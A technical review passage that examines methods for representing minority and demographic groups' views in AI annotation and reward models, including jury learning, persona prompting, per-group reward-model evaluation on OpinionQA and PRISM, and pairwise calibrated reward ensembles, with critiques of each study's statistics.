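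To test whole juries, Gordon and colleagues took 550 comments, each rated by ten people, and compared the mean of the ten predicted ratings with the mean of the ten real ones. The error was 0.27, against 0.41 for the pooled classifier. If the model's errors for individual jurors, about 0.61 each, were independent, averaging ten of them would reduce the error to roughly 0.61/√10, or 0.19. The actual error is higher, which suggests that the model is often wrong about several jurors in the same direction, although these comments may have been harder.

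### The juries that moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 content moderators from Discord and Reddit to each design a jury for an imaginary platform, and could analyse 16 of the juries. The original annotator pool was 74% White, but the moderators gave non-White jurors about nine seats in twelve, 2.9 times their share of that pool. Thirteen moderators said they were aiming for diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten gave preference to groups that the sample comments had targeted.

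The pooled classifier was especially bad at predicting the votes of the people whom the moderators wanted on their juries. Its error for them was 1.05, compared with 0.62 for jury learning. On average, the moderators' juries reached a different verdict from the pooled classifier on 13.6% of comments. Two annotators disagreed about these comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for comments where the verdicts matched.

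The choice of jurors probably mattered less than the 13.6% suggests. The moderators' juries also used a different and more accurate model than the pooled classifier, which would have changed some verdicts with any jury. A cleaner comparison would run the same model with two sets of juries, one filled in the original pool's proportions and the other chosen by the moderators, and count the verdicts that differed. Even then, a changed verdict would be an improvement only if the predicted votes were right.

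### Seats do not correct bad predictions

The main objection to jury learning is that a panel represents a group only if the model predicts the group's votes correctly. Members of group Y might rate the comment in the earlier example 2.0, for instance, but a model trained on ratings from few of them might predict 0.7, closer to everyone else's rating.

| Seats for Y, out of 12 | Score if the model predicts 2.0 for Y | Score if the model predicts 0.7 for Y |
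|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 1.07 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 2.00 | 0.70 |

If the model wrongly predicts how Y's members would vote, even a jury made up entirely of them would find the comment "not toxic". Drawing 100 juries wouldn't expose the problem, because they would all rely on the same faulty predictions and would probably agree. The share of juries that agree measures how much the verdict depends on which members are drawn, not whether the model predicts their votes accurately. Taking the median protects against errors about a few jurors but, as Gordon and colleagues acknowledge, it is less effective against errors that affect most of them.

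The risk is greatest for small groups, where the model's predictions depend most on other people's ratings. Only 54 annotators in the test data were conservative Hispanic men. At about 20 ratings each, they would have supplied around 1,100 ratings. Moderators specified some jury seats that required more people with a particular combination of traits than the dataset contained, and the researchers had to drop those seats.

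Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, later rebuilt the jury learning model with a newer text encoder and tested it on five datasets, including DICES-350 and the toxicity comments it was developed on. It was often the second-best method, but it did much worse on the toxicity comments. One likely reason is that the overlap between annotators in the training and test sets was only 40% there, compared with 85% to 92% for the other datasets. An annotator embedding doesn't help predict the ratings of someone who wasn't in the training data. Jury learning only seats annotators from its own dataset, so the original test was closer to its intended use. The retest is more informative about whether a panel can stand in for people who have never rated anything.

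### The dispute over demographics

Practitioners describe seats in demographic terms, so it matters whether demographics help predict how a person will vote. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this on part of the same toxicity data, with about 112,000 ratings from 5,002 annotators. They started from a model introduced in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), which gives each annotator a separate output layer on top of a shared language model. They inserted layers for demographic groups between the shared model and the output layers, so that predictions for all women, for example, passed through one layer and predictions for all men through another. As a control, they randomly shuffled annotators among the groups, which kept the extra layers but removed their link to demographics.

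The group layers made no significant difference. On a 100-point scale that gives toxic and non-toxic ratings equal weight, the model's score for women was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with them and 62.4 with shuffled groups. The corresponding scores for men were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. The results for age, education and sexual orientation were similar. Orlikowski and colleagues link this to the ecological fallacy, and suggest that a group's average adds little information about someone whose earlier ratings the model already has.

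They also warn against comparing the scores of different groups, because people in different groups mostly rated different comments. The six-point gap between men and women therefore doesn't prove that the model served women worse. The same caution applies to the group errors reported for jury learning.

This finding and that of Gordon and colleagues could easily both be true, because the two teams made different comparisons. Gordon and colleagues found that adding groups helped a little when the model had no other information about the annotators, and that identifying individual annotators helped much more. Orlikowski and colleagues found that adding groups didn't help once the model could already identify individual annotators.

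A follow-up, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), looked at why groups sometimes appear to help. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, an open language model, to predict individual ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, using the kind of output layer found in reward models. Some versions received only the text. Others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

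When the test annotators had also appeared in training, demographics improved the predictions, but ID numbers improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using ID numbers alone. For new annotators, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone, which suggests that the model had not learned how groups such as older women tend to rate.

Orlikowski and colleagues then compared annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the test set with those whose combination was common. Adding demographics helped most for the unique combinations and gave no consistent gain for the common ones. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can use it to predict her labels from her own annotation habits. A researcher who saw the improved score might wrongly conclude that the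 model had learned something about Hispanic women.

The ID numbers also helped most on the texts that annotators disagreed about most, where they brought the predicted spread of ratings closer to the real one. So their benefit doesn't come only from fitting the majority view better. Predictions were still worse on these texts than on those where annotators mostly agreed.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) provide the best evidence on the other side in *When the Majority is Wrong*, which also uses the toxicity comments. They described each annotator to a language model in a few sentences. Some descriptions covered demographics, and others covered survey answers, such as what the person reads online and whether they have been a target of toxic content.

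| Information given to the model | Error on individual ratings |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.88 |
| Text and ID | 0.92 |
| Text and demographics | 0.79 |
| Text and survey answers | 0.79 |
| Text, demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |
| Text, demographics, survey answers and ID | 0.74 |

Here demographics helped, but annotator IDs made predictions worse. The IDs may have failed because Fleisig and colleagues added them to the text as codes, which they suggest a language model uses poorly. Jury learning, which gives each annotator a learned embedding, benefited greatly from IDs on the same data. In 2025, Orlikowski and colleagues also put IDs in the text and found large gains, but they used a much larger model and had an average of 56 ratings per person, compared with about 20 in the toxicity data.

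Descriptions may improve predictions partly by letting the model recognise individual annotators. The data that Fleisig and colleagues used had no annotator IDs, so they assigned one to each distinct set of demographic and survey answers. Fewer than 9% of these sets belonged to more than one annotator, so a full description usually identified a single person. Testing the model on annotators it had never seen would show how much of the improvement from 0.88 to 0.69 remains.

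Xu and colleagues provide evidence that demographics help, and it is harder to explain this way. Their model contains several small expert networks and uses the annotator's identity and demographics, along with the text, to choose two or three of them for each prediction. On the toxicity comments, where the overlap between training and test annotators was low, it had the lowest error in every demographic group among the models they compared. It did less well on DICES-350, where demographics were only weakly related to the ratings. Shuffling the group labels, as Orlikowski and colleagues did in 2023, would show how much of the model's success on toxicity depends on the demographics and how much on the design of the network.

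Groups don't have to be demographic. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by how often they agree with one another and trains a model for each cluster. These models predicted ratings better than a majority-vote model or separate models for each annotator. Such clusters may capture real divisions of opinion more accurately than race or gender does. But they are less useful for choosing a jury, because a practitioner who wants Black women represented can't tell from a cluster number whether they are.

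On balance, a person's past ratings are the best predictor of their votes. Demographics may help when those ratings are missing, but the gains are uneven and easy to overstate. Questions about experience and attitudes look more promising, and they are less intrusive than questions about sexual orientation or religion.

Fleisig and colleagues also use groups in a way that doesn't depend on this dispute. A second model predicts which group a comment targets, and the system then uses the predicted ratings of annotators from that group. Practitioners therefore don't have to decide whose views matter for each comment. The system predicted the targeted group's average rating 22% better than a model that didn't account for individual differences.

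### Replacing jurors with personas

A cheaper way to assemble a panel is to skip the annotators and tell a language model to answer as, for example, a 45-year-old Black woman with a college degree. This needs no earlier ratings, so a practitioner can fill any seat, even one that no annotator in the dataset matches. But the answers depend entirely on what the language model already associates with those traits.

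Xu and colleagues tested four open language models this way on their five datasets. They gave each model a demographic description, had it write brief reasoning and a rating, and compared its ratings with those of real annotators. They also calculated the error from always guessing the dataset's average rating.

| Dataset | Llama 3.3 70B with personas | Always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|
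| Safety (DICES-350) | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Offensiveness | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Toxicity | 0.93 | 1.05 |
| Politeness | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Doctors' communication with patients | 1.02 | 0.87 |

Llama 3.3 70B was the best of the four models overall and beat the constant guess on three datasets. The other three models beat that guess only once in fifteen attempts. Xu and colleagues describe the agreement with real annotators as moderate, but much of that agreement could come from reading the text well. Neither of their baselines was the same language model without a persona, so the scores don't show whether the demographic description helped.

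They found no general gap in error between large and small demographic groups, with a few exceptions, such as politeness annotators who had not finished high school. This is reassuring about accuracy but is weak evidence of representation, because a model that ignores its persona will have a similar error for two groups that agree on most items. Movva and colleagues found that GPT-4 behaved much like this on DICES, where a persona usually left its rating unchanged.

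Xu and colleagues also added persona ratings to their own model's training data. This helped on offensiveness and safety but not on doctors' communication, where ratings may depend more on people's own experience of illness and healthcare. Where the extra ratings helped, randomly chosen personas were more useful than ones selected to bring in opposing views. That would be surprising if the personas were contributing the perspectives of missing groups.

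In 2025, Orlikowski and colleagues tried demographic prompts without training. Adding the demographics had inconsistent effects, and the models predicted individual ratings poorly. Xu and Jurgens cite similar evidence that persona descriptions explain only a small part of the variation between people, and add that the results depend heavily on the prompt and the language model.

Personas can also make a group look more uniform than it is. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) compared four language models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. The models misrepresented the groups and understated the differences within them. The paper also warns that prompting with an identity encourages the idea that identity determines what a person thinks. As Orlikowski and colleagues argue, training on individuals' own ratings could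 avoid some of these problems, because the model can then learn that two people with the same traits rate differently.

Flattening can reverse a verdict even when each persona correctly gives its group's most common view. Suppose 60% of group Y and 25% of group X would call a comment toxic, and a jury has seven seats for Y and five for X. Real members would cast about 7 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.25 = 5.5 votes for "toxic" on average, so the jury would usually fall short of a majority. If every persona gives its group's most common answer, all seven of Y's seats vote "toxic" and the jury calls the comment toxic by seven votes to five. The 40% of Y who disagree get no votes, so a minority within a minority group has even less influence than before.

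Developers could make this worse by testing personas against the wrong people. The replacement test by Omar and colleagues favours models that follow the larger group. They simulated ten annotators split into two groups, with splits ranging from nine and one to five and five. A model that faithfully followed the smaller group rarely passed, because it disagreed with most of the pool, but this disadvantage disappeared as the groups approached equal size. Developers who check personas against a mixed pool will therefore tend to reject the ones that represent a minority best. They should instead compare each persona with real members of its own group.

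## Scoring reward models group by group on OpinionQA and PRISM

An ordinary reward model, unlike the jury learning model, gives an answer the same score whoever is choosing. To find out whose views its scores reflect, researchers have to compare them with the answers of real groups. One approach turns the scores into a distribution of opinions and measures its distance from each group's soft label. Another measures accuracy for each group.

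Alignment scores and prediction accuracy can give very different impressions of the same model. Elle gave a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project an alignment score of 0.853 out of 1 with participants in the PRISM dataset. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, the same model predicted only 58.6% of choices by PRISM participants from seven countries, not far above chance.

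### From rewards to opinions

Elle tested seven open reward models in 2024, mostly on two datasets of opinions. OpinionQA contains 493 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans, with the answers of 60 overlapping demographic groups, such as Republicans, people over 65 and people with low incomes. In PRISM, people from different countries talked with chatbots, often about controversial subjects, and scored the replies. The minority in both datasets is a demographic group.

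Elle gave the reward model each question with each possible answer in turn, and converted the rewards into predicted shares with a softmax:

P(c given q) = exp(r(q, c)) / [exp(r(q, c₁)) + … + exp(r(q, cₙ))]

Here r(q, c) is the reward for answer c to question q, and the sum covers all n possible answers. With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The alignment score then compares the predicted shares with the group's real ones:

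alignment = average over questions of (1 − distance between the two sets of shares / largest possible distance)

A score of 1 means a perfect match on every question. OpinionQA answers have a natural order, for instance from "a very good thing" to "a very bad thing", so Elle used the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how many steps along the scale the predicted answers are from the real ones. PRISM replies have no such order, so Elle used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares the shares option by option.

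Alignment with all PRISM respondents ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for the larger of two Pythia models. Scores varied more between models than between groups, but the models tended to rank the groups in a similar order. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. The models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education, and further from some religious groups and from people at the political extremes.

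Agreement between models varied by trait, with a correlation of 0.91 for income groups but only 0.30 for ethnic groups and 0.05 for citizens and non-citizens. On PRISM, the correlations for individual traits ranged from 0.08 to 0.66, so the evidence for a shared order is weaker there. Elle also reports the same test statistic, 295.7, for the differences on both datasets, which suggests a copying error in one of them.

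### Opinion or scale

The softmax uses the raw rewards, and each model has its own scale. If one model's rewards are ten times as large as another's, its predicted shares will be much more lopsided, even if both models rank every answer identically. We can illustrate how much this could matter with a group whose members split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four ordered answers, and hypothetical models whose rewards fall or rise by an equal step from each answer to the next.

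| Model's order of the four answers | Step between rewards | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the group's | 0.4 | 0.98 |
| Same as the group's | 5 | 0.67 |
| No preference | 0 | 0.83 |
| Reverse of the group's | 0.1 | 0.79 |

A model that ranks the answers backwards gets a better score than one that ranks them correctly, because its small rewards keep its predictions close to an even split. Elle suggests that more capable models might achieve better absolute alignment, but dividing a model's rewards by a constant could have the same effect.

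The scales of real reward models differ by far more than this. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) gave five leading reward models pairs of sentences about workers that differed only in the gender of a pronoun. The average size of the score gap for an occupation was 0.002 for one model and 26.975 for another. A softmax would turn the first gap into a split of 50.05% to 49.95% and the second into near certainty. Ghazaryan and Dönmez attribute the larger figure to that model's reward scale rather than to an unusually strong bias, and compare models only by which sentence scores higher. Nothing in the formula prevents scale from affecting Elle's scores, but the size of the effect is unknown because Elle tested different models.

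The scale of the rewards could also explain some of the models' agreement on how the groups rank. A model that gives every answer the same probability scores 0.83 for the group in the example, but only 0.63 for a group that splits 70%, 20%, 10% and 0%. Any set of models with small rewards would therefore rank the first group above the second, whatever opinions they favoured. People at the political extremes, who were among the groups with poor alignment, probably give more one-sided answers than moderates do. A simple check, which Elle did not include, would be to score the equal-probability model on every group. If it ranked the groups much as the seven reward models do, the 0.67 would be weak evidence of shared opinions.

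Elle argues that absolute alignment matters less because training a chatbot depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers. This is partly right, since multiplying every reward by ten and dividing the training strength β by ten would in theory produce the same chatbot. But training magnifies a large gap between rewards more than a small one, so two reward models with identical rankings can produce different chatbots.

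The PRISM scores also seem inconsistent with the paper's definition of the human shares as the proportion of respondents who chose each answer. Participants wrote their own prompts, so a typical prompt has one respondent, and its soft label would give 100% to that person's choice. If a model favoured a different reply, its distance from that label would be at least 0.56. The OpenAssistant model's average distance was 0.147, so it would have to have ranked the person's choice first at least 74% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with its 58.6% accuracy on pairs, even allowing for the different samples. The human shares were probably less one-sided, perhaps because Elle calculated them from the participants' numerical scores, though the paper doesn't say so.

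Dividing all of a model's rewards by a fitted temperature before the softmax would remove the differences in overall scale. A researcher could choose the temperature that best fits everyone's answers to half the questions, then measure each group's alignment on the other half. The uniform baseline would still be necessary, because groups differ in how much their members disagree with each other.

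The wording of the prompt is another possible source of error. Developers train reward models on chatbot replies, not on survey answers such as "a very good thing". Elle varied the format of one survey question and found no significant change in how the models ranked its answers, but used a single format for everything else. Ghazaryan and Dönmez, however, found that one 70-billion-parameter reward model correctly picked the more pleasant of two situations 42% of the time when the prompt posed a fixed question, and 69% of the time when it explicitly asked for a pleasant situation.

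### Telling a reward model whom to represent

If a reward model could take on a group's viewpoint when told to, a developer could use one model for everybody. Elle tried three kinds of instruction on OpinionQA, covering traits that ranged from age and income to how often people attend religious services. The first was a short first-person description, such as "I was born as a female". The second was to answer as a member of the group. The third was a question about the trait, with its answer, placed before the survey question.

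None of the instructions reliably brought a model closer to the group described in the instruction, and most models matched the groups better without them. The instructions changed the scores by a statistically detectable amount, but the effect sizes were only 0.06 to 0.15. On a separate stereotype test, the instructions made two of the five models tested more likely to prefer the stereotyped sentence.

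Scale complicates this result too. If an instruction reversed the order of the answers in the earlier example, alignment would fall by 0.33 for the model with steps of 5, but by only 0.08 if the steps were 0.1. So a small change in alignment can accompany a large change in ranking. But scale wouldn't explain why the unsteered models usually did better. The failure also fits how developers train reward models, since ordinary preference data rarely contain a persona to follow. Elle's models are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

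### Predicting a country's own choices

Per-group accuracy avoids the problem of scale because it depends only on which answer scores higher. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* applies it to PRISM participants from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. The researchers treated each country's participants as a minority and excluded the United States and the United Kingdom because they considered them the majority. They turned each participant's scores into pairs of a preferred and a less preferred reply, and kept about 15% of each country's participants for testing. The percentages they report imply about 2,265 test pairs, ranging from 122 for Mexico to 462 for Chile.

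They started with a general reward model trained on broad preference data. The baseline continues training this model on all of a country's pairs, which produces a separate model for each country. Their own method, SCPO, first removes pairs on which the general model gives the participant's choice a probability above a threshold, since these add little that is specific to the country. It then applies the weights described earlier, which reduce the influence of the largest remaining disagreements because they may be noise.

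When training started from the OpenAssistant model, average accuracy over the seven countries rose from 58.6% to 62.1% with ordinary training and to 62.7% with SCPO. Tuning SCPO's settings raised its accuracy to 63.4%, but this is probably too high. The paper describes no separate data for choosing the settings, and the tuned values are the ones that gave the highest averages on the test pairs.

The paper highlights a gain of up to seven points, which comes from Mexico, where SCPO reached 67.7% and ordinary training 60.9%. The standard error of each accuracy would be over four points even if Mexico's 122 pairs were independent, which they aren't because they come from a small number of people. When the researchers started from Tülu 3, a larger and more recent reward model, ordinary training raised average accuracy only from 62.5% to 62.9%. The best version of SCPO, which used the weights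 but not the filter, added another 0.15 points.

The researchers included a good control for the filter. They trained on the same number of randomly chosen pairs, with the same weights, and average accuracy was 60.3%, compared with 63.7% for the filtered pairs. The gain therefore came from which pairs they kept, not from having fewer.

It is unclear whether the models learned anything about particular countries. Training on Chilean pairs might help because the model learns what Chileans prefer, or because it learns PRISM's style of conversation, in which the candidate replies don't vary much. Testing each country's model on every country's pairs would distinguish these explanations. If each model did best on its own country, that would be evidence of national differences. All the conversations used are in English, so even this test would provide little evidence about people in Chile or Mexico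 who would rather use Spanish.

The paper's largest average gain is on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who gave each answer. Similarity to those shares rose from 83.0% for the general model to 89.7% with SCPO. However, the researchers tested only four countries and left out two where ordinary training had beaten SCPO on PRISM. They also used the Jensen-Shannon distance between reward scores and survey shares, as Elle did for PRISM, so training that merely made the rewards smaller could have produced some of the gain.

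### When the test pairs are another model's mistakes

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* also reports accuracy on a dissent subset, made up of every test pair where the general model scored the reply the participant rejected above the one they chose. Judging from the reported percentages, this subset has about 933 pairs, or 41% of the total.

The general model scores 0% on this subset because the researchers selected the pairs that it got wrong. Random guessing scores 50%. Any model that starts as a copy of the general one also starts at 0%, so its accuracy here partly measures how far training has moved it from the general model. The results with the OpenAssistant model show this problem. The last column is not in the paper but can be calculated from its other figures.

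| Model | All pairs | Pairs the general model got wrong | Pairs the general model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 58.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary training | 62.1% | 27.4% | 87% |
| SCPO, weights only | 61.1% | 18.2% | 92% |
| SCPO, before tuning | 62.7% | 40.6% | 78% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% | 36% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The model trained with only the filter scores highest on the dissent subset but below chance overall. It was trained only on pairs that the general model got wrong or was uncertain about, and it learned to reverse many of that model's judgements. A program that always reversed them would score 100% on the dissent subset without containing any information about Chile or Mexico. The researchers warn that a high score may indicate a skewed model.

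Compared with ordinary training, SCPO before tuning gains 13 points on the pairs that the general model got wrong and loses 8 or 9 on the rest. These changes nearly cancel out, so overall accuracy barely changes. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much more a developer values representing the dissenting choices, some of which may not deserve to be represented.

Mistakes are over-represented in the dissent subset. Suppose a country's real preferences match the general model on 800 of 1,000 pairs, and participants slip at random on 10% of all pairs. The dissent subset will contain 180 genuine disagreements and 80 slips, so 31% of it is error. A model that predicted everyone's real preferences perfectly would score only 69% on this subset. Some of the paper's examples also look more like noise than cultural differences. One of the replies with the most extreme disagreement answers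 a question about slices of cheesecake and then turns into computer code.

A fairer dissent subset would be selected independently of the models being compared. Ideally, several people from each country would judge the same pairs. Researchers could then select pairs on which most of one country's participants disagree with most of the others, and score the models on the votes of participants who played no part in the selection. This is impossible with PRISM because a typical prompt has one respondent. The next best option is to use an unrelated reward model to select the pairs. If researchers used Tülu 3 to select pairs for the models that started from OpenAssistant, the OpenAssistant model would no longer score zero by construction, although the two general models may share some mistakes.

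On the existing dissent subset, the fairest comparisons are between models with the same starting point and the same amount of training data. The random control matches the model trained on the filtered pairs in both respects. The control scored 20.6%, and the filtered-pairs model scored 29.0%. The filtered-pairs model also had higher overall accuracy, so it did more than reverse the general model's judgements. But both scores are well below 50%, so both models usually agreed with the general model rather than the participant.

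### Average, worst-group and gap scores

Besides the average, which large groups usually dominate, a researcher can summarise the group accuracies with the worst-group score or the gap. The worst-group score is the lowest accuracy of any group, and the gap is the difference between the highest and the lowest.

Zhao and colleagues provide a case where these scores disagree. Besides the simulation with five styles of answer, they simulated 100 users from the scores of ten existing reward models. Each user's preferences were a weighted mixture of the ten, but the settings put almost all the weight on one model, so the 100 users had only about ten different tastes. The researchers calculated how often the other users would make the same choices as each user, and defined the minority by unusual taste, as the 15 users with the least agreement from others.

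An ordinary Bradley-Terry model correctly predicted 56.7% of the minority's choices and 87.9% of the majority's. P-RLHF, an earlier personalised method that gives each user an embedding, reached 70.3% and 89.3%. PAFO, the method Zhao and colleagues propose, also uses user embeddings and adds examples of each user's past choices. It first trains a model on all users, then trains copies of it further on minority users to make specialists. Finally, it trains a single model to reproduce both the users' actual choices and the score gaps from whichever model suits each user's group. This final model doesn't require a user's group as input.

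| Model | Minority | Majority | Average | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 86.5% | 70.3% | 19.0 |
| Minority specialist | 86.7% | 74.5% | 76.3% | 74.5% | 12.2 |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 88.7% | 75.0% | 16.1 |

The minority specialist has the smallest gap but the lowest average. Its worst-group score is almost the same as PAFO's, although the majority is now its worst group. In the simulation with five styles, the specialist's majority accuracy fell to 49.4%, about the same as guessing. A small gap is therefore not enough by itself, since a model that guesses at random has a gap of zero. Zhao and colleagues set the stricter goal of improving at least one group without making any other worse. In the simulation with 100 users, PAFO meets this goal relative to P-RLHF.

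PAFO's accuracy for minority users is 18.3 points higher than the ordinary Bradley-Terry model's but 4.7 points higher than P-RLHF's. A much simpler method, which gives minority users' choices slightly more weight in training, reached 73.3%. PAFO's lead over this method is only five correct predictions out of the minority's 300 test choices. In the simulation with five styles, where the minority made 1,500 test choices, the lead was similar at 1.7 points. PAFO also had higher majority accuracy than the simpler method in both simulations, so it may still be better, but the simpler method achieves most of the improvement over the ordinary model.

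The worst-group score also changes the comparison by country. With the OpenAssistant model, SCPO had a better average than ordinary training both before and after tuning, because of gains in countries such as Mexico and Canada. But the lowest accuracy for any country was 59.9% with ordinary training, 59.2% with SCPO before tuning and 59.9% with SCPO after tuning. The gap between countries was 6.0 points with ordinary training, and SCPO widened it to 8.5 before tuning and 8.0 after.

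Worst-group scores are also flawed, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. If a model were equally accurate for seven groups with 300 choices each, its measured worst-group score would typically be about 4 points below its true accuracy. With 60 such groups, the number Elle used, the gap would be about 6.5 points. A researcher who divides people more finely will therefore tend to get a lower worst-group score, even if the model is equally accurate for everyone. One solution is to identify the worst group with half of the data and measure its accuracy with the other half.

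## Pairwise calibration: matching the share of people who prefer each answer

Scoring a reward model group by group requires knowing which group each annotator belongs to, which many preference datasets don't record. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* sets a goal that needs only the vote counts. The developer trains several reward models instead of one, and the share of models that score an answer higher than the alternative should equal the share of annotators who prefer it. The minority on each pair is the annotators who chose the less popular answer, regardless of which group they belong to.

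### Counting reward models as votes

Suppose a developer has a set of k reward models, called an ensemble, and gives each one a weight α, with the weights adding up to 1. On a pair of answers A and B, each model votes for the answer it scores higher. The ensemble's share for A is the total weight of the models that vote for A:

p̂ = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

Here v is 1 for a model that scores A higher and 0 for one that scores B higher. If p* is the share of all annotators who prefer A, then

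calibration error = average over pairs of (p̂ − p*)²

A single reward model puts all the weight on one answer, so its p̂ is always 0 or 1. If 70% of annotators prefer A, its lowest possible error is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, which it gets by choosing A. Three equally weighted models that split two to one in favor of A have a p̂ of 0.667 and an error of about 0.001. Two models with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 could match the annotators' split exactly.

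The single model does so badly because the criterion ignores the size of the score gap. A Bradley-Terry model with a gap of 0.85 predicts a 70% chance that a person prefers A, so its error would be zero if the criterion used predicted probabilities. The researchers count only the order because hard training magnifies even small gaps. They present this as a simplification, which is less accurate for gentler training because more of the 70/30 split is preserved.

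An ensemble can also match votes that no single Bradley-Terry model can. In the earlier example with three answers, 60 people ranked them A, B, C and 40 ranked them B, C, A. Everyone preferred B to C, so a Bradley-Terry model needs a huge score gap between those two. It also has to score A above B, because 60% preferred A to B. The gap between A and C is then even larger, so the model predicts that nearly everyone prefers A to C, when only 60% did. An ensemble of two reward models, one for each ranking, matches all three votes with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

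Because the error is squared, small minorities contribute little to it. If every model in the ensemble ranks the majority's answer higher, the error on that pair is 0.16 when the minority is 40% but only 0.0025 when it is 5%. The average error can therefore be low even if no model ever ranks a 5% minority's preferred answer higher.

### Small ensembles, outliers and a hard search

The researchers proved that an ensemble doesn't have to be large. If you choose k annotators at random and build a reward model for each that reproduces their preferences perfectly, the ensemble works like a poll of k people. Its expected squared error on a pair is p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some choice of annotators must do at least as well as the average, so 25 reward models are enough for a squared error of 0.01, however large the population. The proof shows that such an ensemble exists but not how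 to build it, since nobody knows the annotators' complete preferences. A random poll of 25 would also miss a 5% minority entirely about 28% of the time.

Outliers are reward models that rank answers differently from unusually many people. A model's disagreement score is the chance that it and a random annotator rank a random pair of answers differently. The researchers proved that a developer can remove models whose scores are several times the lowest achievable score without losing too much calibration. Removing them is meant to keep out extreme views that most annotators would reject.

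But an ordinary minority view can also have a high disagreement score. In the earlier example, a group of 80 people and a group of 20 disagree on 30 out of 100 pairs. A reward model that matches the larger group disagrees with a random annotator 6% of the time, and one that matches the smaller group does so 24% of the time. If the developer sets the cut-off at three times the lowest score, which the theorem allows, the smaller group's model is removed and only the larger group's remains. The calibration error then rises from zero to only 0.012, so it barely reflects the loss of the minority view.

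The researchers also proved that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with exactly known shares. For ten answers, 46 reward models would always be enough, but no known method finds them efficiently as the number of answers grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The problem is hard partly because some combinations of shares are impossible, and checking whether a large table of shares is possible is itself a hard problem. For example, 80% of people can't prefer A to B while 80% prefer B to C and 80% prefer C to A, because anyone with a consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three.

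### Training one model at a time

In practice, the researchers settle for approximate calibration and add reward models one by one. The first model trains on soft labels. Each later model trains on the difference between the observed share and the ensemble's current share, which focuses its training on the pairs the ensemble gets most wrong. After each addition, the method recalculates all the weights. If the first model votes for A on the 70/30 pair, the ensemble's share for A is 0.3 too high. A second model that votes for B with a weight of 0.3 would correct it.

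The printed formula doesn't quite do this. It trains the new model's predicted probability for the first-listed answer towards the remaining difference. If A comes first, the difference is −0.3, which pushes the new model towards B. If B comes first, the difference is +0.3, which pushes the new model towards giving B a 30% chance and so favouring A. The formula may be a simplified version of what the researchers ran.

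They trained ensembles of eight reward models, all starting from Llama 3 8B, on each of four datasets.

| Dataset | Who voted | Average votes per pair | Average share for the winning answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | People | 4.0 | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 3.5 | 74% |
| PersonalLLM | Other reward models | 10 | 76% |
| Reddit TL;DR (summaries of posts) | People | 7.6 | 84% |

On prompts kept out of training, two to four reward models were enough to bring the error below the single-model floor on every dataset, and the gains tapered off at around six. The floor is the error of a hypothetical reward model that picks the answer most annotators preferred on every test pair. No real model could do that, so the comparison looks demanding.

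Beating the floor is easy when annotators disagree a lot. Consider two equally weighted reward models that contradict each other on every pair. Their share is always 50%, which contains no information about anyone's preferences. Yet their error on a 70/30 pair is (0.5 − 0.7)² = 0.04, less than half the floor of 0.09. Averaged over a dataset, the floor minus their error is 0.75 minus the average winning share. If the test pairs resemble the rest of the data, this ensemble's error would be below the floor by 0.12 on MultiPref and 0.01 on HelpSteer2, but above it by 0.01 on PersonalLLM and 0.09 on Reddit TL;DR.

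The Reddit TL;DR result is therefore the most convincing, although its dataset is the smallest, with 3,217 pairs. PersonalLLM can't show whether an ensemble matches people, because its voters are reward models. A better baseline for all four datasets would be a single Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels and scored on its predicted probabilities.

The researchers also checked whether the models in an ensemble had different preferences. Each model ranked 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, and the rankings differed considerably, though less so for Reddit TL;DR. One hand-picked example uses a prompt about whether the Bible is based on facts. The responses that five of the models ranked first varied in tone, length and emphasis, but all hedged. The researchers count this as a success because the models differed without going to contradictory extremes. Someone who believes that the Bible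 is literally true, or entirely invented, might disagree, but the models could only choose among responses from the same chatbot, which may never have taken either position.

### One model that predicts the share

A developer who only wants to know how people would split may not need an ensemble. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained a single language model to read two answers and state the probability p that a random annotator would prefer the second. In one version, each training pair has just one vote, y, which is 1 if the annotator preferred the second answer and 0 otherwise. The model's reward is 1 − (p − y)², so (p − y)² acts as a penalty. If 70% of annotators prefer the second answer, the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is smallest at p = 0.7. In principle, the model can therefore learn the share without seeing two votes on the same pair.

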